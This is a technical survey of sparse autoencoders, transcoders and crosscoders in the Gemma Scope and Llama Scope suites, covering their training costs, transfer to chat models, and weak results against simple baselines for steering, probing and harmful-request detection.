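Plain transcoders did worse than SAEs on Pythia 160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small and has no gated MLPs. A different group trained these transcoders and SAEs with its own code, using TopK instead of JumpReLU. Model size, gated MLPs, JumpReLU and a bug in Gemma Scope therefore all look less likely to fully explain why the Gemma Scope and GPT-2 results differ. The SAEs in the GPT-2 study may instead have been weak baselines. This evidence comes from only two runs, and one looks odd because the plain transcoder got worse when K doubled from 32 to 64, although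 a larger K should make the task easier.

A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from the input to the output:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

A plain transcoder with 32 active latents can change its output in at most 32 directions for small changes in the input, while a real MLP can respond in far more. The skip path lets the transcoder respond in more directions and adds few parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, $\mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}$ has about 5 million entries, less than 1% of the roughly 600 million parameters in a 131K transcoder.

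Transcoder latents were also easier to explain than SAE latents. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each latent, then used it to judge whether the right tokens had been highlighted in a text. On Gemma 2 2B, Llama's accuracy was 84.6% for the skip transcoder and 80.5% for the SAE. On Pythia 160M with K = 32, it was 86.4% for the skip transcoder, 85.4% for the plain transcoder and 74.6% for the SAE. Most of the gain therefore comes from predicting the output from the input, and the skip path mainly improves fidelity. Transcoders and SAEs scored about the same on sparse probing and absorption.

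Paulo and colleagues recommend that researchers stop training SAEs on MLP outputs and train skip transcoders instead. The evidence is fairly good, but part of the improvement in fidelity comes from the skip path, a dense matrix that nobody has interpreted. The interpretability scores cover only the latents, and Paulo and colleagues leave analysis of the skip path to future work. If that path accounts for much of an MLP's computation, a researcher who reads only the latents will miss it.

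### Latents that span several layers

McDougall and colleagues adopted skip transcoders for Gemma Scope 2 and released transcoders with and without the skip path at every layer. The skip path lowered FVU at a given L0. They also cite cross-layer superposition as a reason. If an MLP only carries a feature forward in rotated form, the linear skip path can represent this, so the latents can represent what is new.

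They trained two kinds of network that address cross-layer superposition directly, by giving one latent access to several layers.

**Crosscoders** learn a single set of latents for the residual stream at several layers. Gemma Scope 2's crosscoders are "weakly causal", meaning each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct only that layer and later ones. Each crosscoder covers four layers, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model.

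**Cross-layer transcoders** do the same for MLPs. Each latent reads the input of one layer's MLP and helps predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. Each pair of input and output layers needs its own decoder, so the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B need 351 decoders instead of 26. The number of decoders is probably why only the two smallest models, 270M and 1B, have cross-layer transcoders.

Training these networks from random weights would have been slow, so the team started them from finished single-layer ones. Joining the single-layer latents gave many duplicates, because neighbouring layers often represent the same concept. To remove them, the team went through the layers in order, and for each latent it picked, it excluded the most similar latents in later layers. It then began training with a high target L0 and lowered it over 50,000 steps. In a crosscoder started this way, the decoder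 directions stayed fairly close to their starting values throughout training. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the single-layer latents were good approximations to what the crosscoder needed. It could also mean that training from a good starting point never moves far, whatever the best solution is.

The comparison between cross-layer and single-layer transcoders used attribution graphs, which show the latents active on a prompt and how strongly each influences the others and the predicted token. The measure was how many latents were needed to account for a given share of the total influence. Cross-layer transcoders needed fewer than single-layer ones, and the skip path reduced the number for both. The plotted example covers only one prompt on Gemma 3 1B, but the results are reported to generally match earlier findings from Anthropic. A smaller graph is easier to read, but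 it isn't necessarily a correct account of what the model did.

### Base-model SAEs on chat models

Nearly all the SAEs in Gemma Scope and all those in Llama Scope were trained on activations from base models, but most people use chat models. Both suites would be much less useful if their SAEs failed on chat models.

To test whether SAEs trained on the base model also work on the chat model, Lieberum and colleagues trained a few SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They generated 1,024 responses with that model and reconstructed its residual-stream activations with both kinds of SAE. The base SAEs increased the loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did. The gap in FVU was larger.

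Gemma Scope hypothesizes that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and also adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. Missing the new features would then increase FVU but hardly affect the loss. Rescaling the chat activations to the average length of the base activations lowered L0 but very slightly worsened the trade-off between L0 and fidelity.

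The comparison favors the base SAEs because the chat SAEs were not trained on real conversations. The team trained them on the chat model's activations, but used the same pretraining documents as for the other SAEs, with the markers for a user's question and the model's answer placed around them. SAEs trained on conversations might have beaten the base SAEs by more.

Delta loss can mislead here. Lieberum and colleagues found that inserting a base SAE sometimes reduced the chat model's loss on users' prompts. They explain that chat training doesn't reward a model for predicting what users write, so it may be poor at this, and disturbing it can lower the loss by accident.

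The *Llama Scope* team ran its residual SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT. L0 and delta loss did not get significantly worse except at layer 31, the last layer. The 128K SAE at layer 15 raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and by 0.090 in the chat model, with the same L0. The team suggests that the tasks in the chat model are more robust to the SAE's errors, and doesn't claim that its SAEs fit that model better. The suite has no SAEs trained on the chat model, so we can't tell how much they would reduce the 0.090 increase.

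Delta loss also can't show whether the same latents fire after further training. To test this, Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, each on one task, and used Gemma Scope 2's residual SAEs to compare activations on held-out examples before and after. The raw activations hardly changed direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.96, but the latents changed much more. In the copy trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the cosine similarity between latent vectors fell to 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.557 at layer 22, using SAEs with 262K latents.

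Chopra interprets this as a change in meaning that the raw activations hide. The change is less surprising given that, at a cosine of 0.96, about 8% of the new vector's squared length is perpendicular to the old one. If 50 equally strong latents made up an activation, each would account for 2%, so the change is as large as four of them. A small shift can also push a latent across its threshold, turning it on or off. The experiment covers one small model and has no control showing how much the latents would move after a random change of the same size. Still, a latent may not keep the meaning it had in the original model after fine-tuning, even if the SAE still reconstructs well.

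### Long documents and other kinds of text

Both suites use shorter texts than people now give to language models. The *Llama Scope* team tested its autoencoders on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. Reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data, and it had largely levelled off by then. L0 rose to 55 on these documents. The extra active latents probably reduced the error, so a strict limit of 50 might have given a larger one.

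Reconstruction error also varies with position within the first 1,024 tokens, as Lieberum and colleagues found for 131K SAEs at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. At every site it starts near zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens. It is almost flat after 100 tokens for attention SAEs and takes longer to level off for residual SAEs. For MLP SAEs it peaks at around the tenth token and then falls slightly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention does more when there is more earlier text to draw on, while MLPs do a lot of local work such as recognising short phrases. Because error is lowest on the first few tokens, average error will be lower on very short prompts than on full documents.

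The Gemma Scope paper also reports delta loss on different parts of the Pile, a public collection of texts. The SAEs did best on a set of generated maths problems and worst on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. The maths problems are formulaic, and the SAEs' training text was probably mostly English. An SAE is unlikely to learn a latent for something that rarely appears in its training text, so researchers studying other languages should check the reconstruction on their own text first.

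### Fine-tuning in Gemma Scope 2

For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had the Gemma models generate the responses. They made the chat SAEs by training the finished base SAEs further on these conversations.

They expected few latents to need replacing, because earlier work had found that base SAEs mostly transfer to chat models. Starting from the base SAEs made training converge faster and kept sparsity more stable. It also makes the two sets comparable, because each latent in the chat SAE starts as the base SAE latent with the same number. Researchers can look for the latents that changed most to see what chat training did. However, a feature found only in the chat model has to replace a latent that already represented something else, and a short continuation of training may not be enough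 for that.

They fine-tuned a few SAEs and transcoders in a second way, called end-to-end training, following work by Braun and co-authors (2024) and Karvonen (2025). Ordinary training treats all reconstruction errors of the same size alike. End-to-end training runs the reconstruction through the rest of the language model and also penalises changes in the model's predictions. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\,\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}.$$

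Here MSE is the squared reconstruction error, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Training treats $\alpha$ as a constant, so the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\text{MSE}}{1+\beta}\left(\frac{\nabla\text{MSE}}{\text{MSE}} + \beta\,\frac{\nabla\text{KL}}{\text{KL}}\right).$$

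Each term in the bracket is a relative change. With $\beta = 1$, reducing KL by 1% counts as much as reducing the squared error by 1%, whatever their sizes. One value of $\beta$ can therefore work for many layers, widths and sparsity levels, even though KL tends to be much larger for a residual SAE than for an MLP one. Keeping the MSE term also stops the SAE from producing a vector that gives the right predictions but is very different from the real activation.

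McDougall and colleagues publish no comparison of these SAEs before and after fine-tuning. In such a comparison, a lower delta loss would be weaker evidence than usual, because the SAEs would have been trained on nearly the same quantity.

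## Tokens, storage and compute

Every combination of site, width and sparsity level in a suite is a separate training run, so costs add up quickly.

### Tokens per SAE

Gemma Scope used 4 billion tokens to train each 16K SAE and 16 billion to train each million-latent SAE, a 4-fold increase in tokens for a 64-fold increase in width. At an L0 of 50, the average latent fires about 12 million times during training in a 16K SAE, 3 million times in a 131K SAE and 760,000 times in a million-latent SAE. A million-latent SAE would need 256 billion tokens to match the 16K SAE's average. A latent may need far fewer than 12 million examples, but many latents in a wide SAE fire much less often than the average.

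Neighbouring tokens in a document have similar activations, so a batch taken in reading order would be repetitive. The Gemma Scope team shuffled activations in buckets of about a million, each enough for 244 batches. They suspect that a perfect shuffle of the whole dataset wouldn't have helped much, but they didn't check this systematically.

The best evidence of Llama Scope's token count is in the training settings in *Llama3_1-8B-Base-LXR-32x*, Fudan NLP's Hugging Face repository for the 128K residual-stream SAEs. In the settings for layer 7, K falls to 50 over 78,125 steps. K falls over the first 10% of training, so the full run has about 781,000 steps. That makes 3.2 billion tokens if a batch has 4,096 tokens, as in Gemma Scope, or 1.6 billion if it has 2,048. Both are much less than the 8 billion tokens used to train a Gemma Scope SAE of the same width.

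### What one run costs

An activation vector in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries. At 32 bits (4 bytes) per entry, storing 8 billion vectors from one site in one layer takes about 115 trillion bytes, or 104 tebibytes (TiB).

Lieberum and colleagues report that eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors, take 45 milliseconds to process one batch when training a 131K SAE. Training on eight billion tokens takes 1.95 million batches of 4,096, or about 24 hours. Each batch is 59 megabytes, so the chips need about 1.2 GiB of data per second throughout.

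The arithmetic can also be estimated directly. An SAE of width $M$ on activations with $n$ entries has about $2Mn$ weights. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass, so a run on $T$ tokens takes about

$$12\,M\,n\,T$$

operations. For the 131K SAE this is $4.5 \times 10^{19}$. Assuming five sparsity levels everywhere and ignoring the slightly different vector size at the attention site, the estimate for the whole suite is:

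| SAEs | Runs | Operations per run ($10^{18}$) | Total ($10^{21}$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9B, 16K, every site | 630 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 9B, 131K, every site | 630 | 45 | 28.4 |
| 2B, 16K, every site | 390 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 2B, 65K, every site | 390 | 14.5 | 5.7 |
| 9B, 1M, three layers | 15 | 722 | 10.8 |
| 2B, 1M, three layers | 15 | 464 | 7.0 |
| Width series, 27B, chat and transcoders | about 200 | varies | 4.4 |
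| All | about 2,300 | | about 59 |

Training GPT-3 took about $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so this estimate comes to 19% of GPT-3, close to the "over 20%" in the Gemma Scope paper. In their announcement of the suite, Lieberum and colleagues instead put the figure at about 15% of the compute for training Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute for generating distillation labels (outputs of a larger model that the smaller one learned from). Google trained Gemma 2 9B on about 8 trillion tokens. At the same six operations per weight, that took $4.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and 15% of that is $6.6 \times 10^{22}$, so the two comparisons give about the same amount of compute.

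The 30 runs with a million latents account for about 30% of the total compute, while the more than 1,000 runs with 16K latents account for about 4%. The narrow SAEs take somewhat more chip time than this suggests, because their chips spend more time waiting for data than computing.

Training SAEs at more widths and sparsity levels takes more compute but no more storage, because every run at a site can read the same stored activations. Covering more sites or layers takes more of both. By this arithmetic, storing 8 billion tokens for all 126 sites of the 9B model and all 78 of the 2B model takes about 18 PiB, while the team's estimate is about 17 PiB. The additional tokens for the million-latent SAEs, the three layers of the 27B model and the chat SAEs add about 1.2 PiB more. The rest of the 20 PiB total is probably the "generous buffer" of spare tokens the team kept.

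### Storing activations or regenerating them

Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, though the exact numbers depend on the language model and the infrastructure.

Regenerating activations takes a lot of compute. Getting them from a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B requires running the first half of the model, which takes about 9 billion operations per token. For 8 billion tokens, that is $7.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, more than the $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ needed to train a 131K SAE on them. For a 16K SAE on 4 billion tokens, generating the activations takes about 13 times as many operations as training. If each of the 1,260 runs across all sites of the 9B model had generated its own activations, generation would have taken about $6.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, roughly the compute of the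 entire project.

Running the model once over 8 billion tokens produces the activations for all 126 sites and takes only about as much arithmetic as training three 131K SAEs. A team that knew every setting in advance could therefore train all the SAEs from a single pass and store almost nothing. But all the training runs would have to happen at the same time, and at eight chips each, the 630 wide runs alone would need about 5,000 chips running in sync.

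This makes the tenfold figure harder to interpret, because the team doesn't specify whether "regenerating" covers one site or all of them. Regenerating activations for all sites at once takes about a sixtieth as much arithmetic per site as regenerating them for a single middle layer. A tenfold advantage for storage at one site could therefore become a disadvantage if the team were willing to rerun everything together. It wasn't, because it wanted to sweep $\lambda$ separately from the other settings and retrain individual SAEs at any time, both of which take little compute with stored activations. The team agrees that generating activations during training would be better if the settings were known in advance, or if disk space or reading speed were limited.

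Reading speed could easily have limited training, since five runs at a single site with different values of $\lambda$, each reading 1.2 GiB per second, would need 6 GiB per second. The team solved this with shared data servers. Several servers each read their own slice of a site's stored activations and keep a buffer of batches in memory, and all the training runs at that site take batches from those buffers. If a run falls behind, for example after a crash, the servers can reread the data and supply the batches it missed.

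A sweep over $\lambda$ therefore requires little more disk reading than a single run. The runs don't necessarily train on the same data, or in the same order, so two SAEs at neighbouring sparsity levels can differ slightly in more than $\lambda$. The team considers the gain in efficiency well worth this, and with billions of tokens per run the effect is probably small.

Storing activations as 16-bit numbers would have halved the disk space. The Gemma Scope team tested 16-bit precision only on finished SAEs, and it lists the precision needed for training as an open problem.

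### Llama Scope's approach

The Llama Scope team generates activations during training, which works on as little as one A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. The team estimates that storing the activations would take about 2 TB of disk space.

The 2 TB figure looks much too low. An activation vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, or 8,192 bytes at 16 bits each, so 2 TB holds about 244 million tokens. Storing 1.6 to 3.2 billion tokens for a single site would take 13 to 26 TB, and storing the suite's four vectors per layer for all 32 layers would take 1.7 to 3.4 petabytes. Even the example run in OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs*, a later guide to the group's training software, uses 800 million tokens, which would take 6.6 TB. The 2 TB might be the size of a buffer that training keeps refilling, or of the data for a much shorter run. Correcting the figure strengthens the team's case, since few university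 groups can keep petabytes on fast disks.

Generating activations from a middle layer of Llama takes about 8 billion operations per token, while training on them takes about 1.6 billion for a 32K SAE and 6.4 billion for a 128K one. If each run generates its own activations, this work is repeated, and running Llama accounts for five-sixths of the arithmetic for a 32K SAE. Training all eight SAEs for a layer from the same pass would avoid most of the repetition and reduce Llama's share of the total to about a fifth.

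Training Llama Scope's 256 SAEs took about 3% to 5% as much arithmetic as training Gemma Scope's, not counting the compute used to generate activations. Its runs were fewer and shorter, and no SAE was wider than 128K. Because Llama Scope generated activations during training, each new setting in a sweep required running Llama again. This may be part of the reason the team used K = 50 everywhere and tested K annealing on a single SAE.

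### What the budget ruled out

The gaps in Gemma Scope's coverage are mostly where the costs above are highest.

- **A million latents on every layer.** One such SAE on the 9B model takes 16 times the arithmetic of a 131K SAE, because it is eight times as wide and trains on twice as many tokens. On the same eight chips it would run for about 16 days, and the team moved many of its widest SAEs to newer hardware. Covering just the residual stream at every layer of both models, at five sparsity levels, would have taken about two-thirds of GPT-3's training compute, more than three times the budget for the whole suite.
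- **Every layer of Gemma 2 27B.** Here storage is the bigger problem. Three sites in each of 46 layers would take about 18 PiB, almost doubling what the team stored. Training 131K SAEs on all of them would have added about two-thirds to the compute.

Gemma Scope 2 covered every layer of a 27B model. In their announcement, McDougall and colleagues report storing about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much as for the original Gemma Scope, but they give no figure for compute. Storing activations at three sites, plus the transcoder inputs, for every layer of the five Gemma 3 models takes about 10 MB per token, so 8 billion tokens would take about 83 petabytes. The remainder could hold activations from the chat models, so the total is consistent with token counts like those of the original suite.

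Even with the larger budget, McDougall and colleagues trained the million-latent SAEs and those with the medium L0 of 50 on only four layers of each model. Each L0 target needs a separate training run, so adding the medium L0 at every layer would have increased the number of SAE runs there by half.

### Cheaper training

During training, the decoder of an SAE with 256K latents and an L0 of 50 only has to add up 50 columns, but ordinary matrix code multiplies all 256K, nearly all of them by zero. Skipping the zeros saves at most about half the arithmetic in a single-layer SAE, because the encoder still has to compute every latent. It saves much more in a cross-layer transcoder, which has many more decoders than encoders. A cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 3 1B has 351 decoders and 26 encoders, so skipping the zeros could cut its arithmetic to about a fourteenth.

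McDougall and colleagues do this skipping with code called sparse kernels. They report that the amount of arithmetic then grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. The number of parameters still grows with the square, so they had to split the decoder weights across many chips.

Another approach is to train fewer SAEs. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, train one SAE for several neighbouring layers of the residual stream, which often have similar activations. If generating the activations costs $A$ and training one SAE costs $T$, then $L$ layers cost $A + LT$ with one SAE each and $A + GT$ with $G$ groups. The share saved is

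$$1 - \frac{A + GT}{A + LT},$$

which approaches $1 - G/L$ when $A$ is small compared with the cost of training.

To choose the groups, they measure the average angle between the activations of every pair of layers and repeatedly merge the most similar groups. They take the smallest number of groups for which the largest angular distance within a group, averaged over groups, stays below 0.2. Above that threshold, reconstruction got worse more quickly. Each SAE, whether it serves one layer or several, trains on 1 billion activations. A grouped SAE takes each activation from a randomly chosen layer in its group. The last layer gets its own SAE because its reconstruction error behaves differently.

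The tests used three Pythia models and TopK with K = 128. The table compares the grouped SAEs with a baseline that has a smaller SAE for every layer and uses the same amount of compute. "Loss increase" is the percentage rise in the language model's prediction loss.

| Model | Groups | Compute saved | FVU, grouped | FVU, smaller SAEs | Loss increase, grouped | Loss increase, smaller SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
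| Pythia 160M | 6 | 42.5% | 0.108 | 0.115 | 6.01% | 7.37% |
| Pythia 410M | 9 | 53.3% | 0.138 | 0.146 | 5.94% | 7.10% |
| Pythia 1B | 6 | 53.7% | 0.182 | 0.188 | 6.43% | 8.10% |

Compared with full-sized SAEs on every layer, grouping raised FVU by about 0.015 and the increase in loss by about 0.6 percentage points. Automated interpretability scores barely changed, though Ghilardi and colleagues scored only 64 latents per SAE and describe this evaluation as limited. Evenly sized groups did about as well as the carefully chosen ones on prediction loss, and better on the smallest model. So choosing groups carefully mostly helps FVU, and most of the improvement in loss comes from sharing SAEs between layers.

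The savings would be smaller for a suite like Gemma Scope. The method probably doesn't suit MLP outputs, which differ more between neighbouring layers. The residual stream is one of Gemma Scope's three sites, so halving the compute there would save about a sixth of the total for the SAEs on every layer. The largest model in the experiments has about 1 billion parameters, and Ghilardi and colleagues leave tests on families such as Gemma and Llama to future work.

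Grouping also makes circuit analysis harder. A grouped SAE has one decoder direction per latent for all the layers in its group, so it can't show how the model rotates or rewrites a feature between those layers. Following a computation from layer to layer still requires separate SAEs or one of the multi-layer networks, both of which take more compute to train.

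## How the dictionaries did against simple baselines

Delta loss, L0 and interpretability ratings compare SAEs with each other, but they don't show whether SAEs let researchers do anything they couldn't do otherwise. Starting in January 2025, several groups tested this directly on tasks defined without reference to SAEs, such as making a model write about a given subject or detecting harmful requests.

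### Steering and detecting named concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B (layers 10 and 20) and 9B (layers 20 and 31). For each layer, it took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope's latents. A language model wrote texts that express each concept, plus misleading ones that use a related word in a different sense.

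In the detection task, a method scores texts by how strongly they express the concept. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering task, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero.

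The simplest rival to an SAE needs only labelled examples. Difference in means averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction:

$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{\mathbf{h}\in H^+}\mathbf{h} \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{\mathbf{h}\in H^-}\mathbf{h}.$$

The dot product with $\mathbf{w}$ detects the concept, and adding a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$ to the residual stream steers towards it. Averages over the four layers were:

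| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained on both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Bag of words (counting words) | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent that carries the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen from examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

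The last two rows help to separate the quality of the dictionary from the quality of its labels. Using 144 labelled examples to choose the latent closed about 90% of the detection gap between the SAE and difference in means. Gemma Scope usually had a latent that detected the concept, but the concept's label was attached to a different latent. Still, the latents chosen with examples only matched word counting at detection.

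Choosing the latent from examples didn't improve steering. A latent detects a concept with its encoder direction but steers with its decoder direction, so a latent that detects well can steer badly. Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the poor SAE result to the automatically generated labels, which lean towards particular words and miss abstract concepts.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) is a partial rebuttal. Jørgensen and Hansen kept Gemma Scope and the AxBench scoring but replaced the concept labels with tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fires and predicted the tag when this share passed a threshold. After dropping rare tags and latents with little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 latent–tag pairs per forum that agreed best.

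The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with SAEs of 131K latents each at layers 17 and 32. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference, at roughly 0.6. That is three to four times what AxBench's SAEs scored on the same model. Prompting still did better, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines".

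Better labels are only part of the explanation. The latents Jørgensen and Hansen selected still steered better than randomly chosen ones when used with their original Neuronpedia labels, so the method also finds latents that are unusually good for steering. AxBench measures how a typical labelled latent performs, while the rebuttal measures the best 50 matches for a set of popular topics. The LoRA figure is for AxBench's concepts, and LoRA might have scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the old labels, possibly because the tags are simpler.

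(Jørgensen and Hansen also write that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents. Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this probably accounts for little of the improvement.)

In the rebuttal's one test of the recipe, SAEs with an L0 of about 10 steered about as well as denser ones of the same width. This counts against Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that a low L0 helps explain disappointing steering. However, the denser SAEs may also have been below the L0 of about 200 that the two researchers favoured.

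### Probes on 113 datasets

SAEs might help with probing because a probe on a few meaningful latents is less able to fit accidental patterns than a probe on thousands of raw activation values.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page. They used Gemma Scope at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments with Llama Scope on Llama 3.1 8B. Two co-authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had also worked on Gemma Scope.

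For each dataset, the sparse autoencoder probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers on the raw activations.

The study simulated a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score for each dataset, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Comparing the best SAE probe with the best baseline on test data would have favoured whichever side had more variants. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes. An extra option can lower the test score when it wins on validation data by luck.

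Kantamneni and colleagues also cut the training data to as few as two examples, unbalanced the classes, and flipped up to half the labels. These settings should have favoured SAEs, but SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of them.

The dictionaries also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test sentences into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. The latent did detect the phrase, but more narrowly than its label suggests.

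Several of their experiments changed the SAE and kept everything else fixed:

- **Sparsity.** Probes on SAEs with a higher L0 did better, so they used the highest L0 available at each width. This agrees with the sparse-probing results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.
- **Width.** It made little difference between 16K and a million latents.
- **Architecture.** They compared eight kinds of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, from the original ReLU design to Matryoshka, using SAEs trained for *SAEBench*. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

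Training choices matter a little, but the ones that teams spent the most effort on, such as the activation rule, hardly changed the outcome. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

The choice of baseline mattered more than the training recipe. Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's maximum over the whole text, not just its value on the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced part of this result on 60 datasets, where such probes beat the last-token baseline 19.6% of the time, against 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. But the baseline should also be able to read the whole text, and when they added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the figure dropped to 8.7%. The companion post reports that early advantages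 for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the team looked hard for a strong baseline.

### Detecting harmful requests, with retrained SAEs

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran its own version of this test on a practically useful task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect when a user wants something harmful, even if the request is disguised. The test set included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that weren't in the training data, as well as harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

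An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, including on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 latents together fitted it and did well on similar text, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, where the team had hoped SAEs would have an advantage.

Gemma Scope's chat SAEs may have done worse than the linear probe because they hadn't been trained on real conversations. To test this, the team trained SAEs on the chat model's responses, both from scratch and by fine-tuning the released ones. It also tried resetting some latents to make room for chat-specific concepts, and adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data. The SAEs trained on conversations did better, with no systematic difference between the variants, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

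The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ instead of the real activation $\mathbf{x}$. This probe could use every latent, not just 20, but on the new jailbreaks it was still significantly worse than the probe on $\mathbf{x}$. Some of the useful information was therefore in the error $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. An SAE minimises the average squared error over all tokens, so it can lose a direction that explains little variance even if that direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

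Smith and colleagues don't claim to know whether the SAE failed to learn a concept that the model has, or whether the model has no such concept and the probe found a useful mixture of many. In the second case, an SAE could work as intended and still do worse than the probe. The experiments show that the choice of chat data doesn't fully explain the result, but the team didn't vary everything else in the training setup, so they can't show that no SAE would do well.

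### The change of priorities at Google DeepMind

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had named two main goals: scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. After the harmful-intent experiments, the team decided to put less effort into fundamental SAE research.

Smith and colleagues write that their own result wouldn't have been enough for this, and that they also weighed negative results from AxBench on steering, Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, and a study of unlearning. Successes against proper baselines were few and mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find cases where SAEs beat the baselines. They don't expect transcoders and crosscoders to change this soon, and speculate that the field has over-invested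 in SAEs.

Some of the same people worked on the probing study, the harmful-intent study and Gemma Scope itself, so this evidence is not fully independent. That doesn't make it biased against SAEs. If anything, these researchers had reasons to hope SAEs would do well.

The team moved to other subjects, including how fine-tuning changes a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. It advised those who continued with SAEs to spend less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on known defects and whether a change fixes them. Smith and colleagues cited Matryoshka training as a good example because it had reduced absorption.

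Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 about nine months later. Its Matryoshka training follows this advice, and its fine-tuned chat SAEs use the approach that Smith and colleagues recommended by default. The release doesn't reverse the 2025 decision. The suite's paper plays down research into new SAE architectures, and a team can stop looking for better SAEs and still publish a large set for others to use.

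### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

The comparisons so far test whether SAEs are useful. Another group of tests checks whether the usual scores would be worse if there were nothing to find.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained their own TopK SAEs (K = 32) on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of each model with random weights. Some copies had all their weights randomized and scaled to match the trained weights, some kept the trained token embeddings, and some were the model before its first training step. As a control, they also fed the trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared.

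A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used it to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a text. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random copies overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random copies was wider on the smallest models. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for the two. Most of the SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens, but a subset trained on a billion gave similar results.

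The activations of a transformer with random weights still carry information about the input token, because the same token always enters as the same vector. An SAE can therefore learn one latent for "cat" and another for "Monday", both of which are easy to explain. The interpretability score measures how well an explanation predicts when a latent fires, so these latents can score well even though the model has learned nothing.

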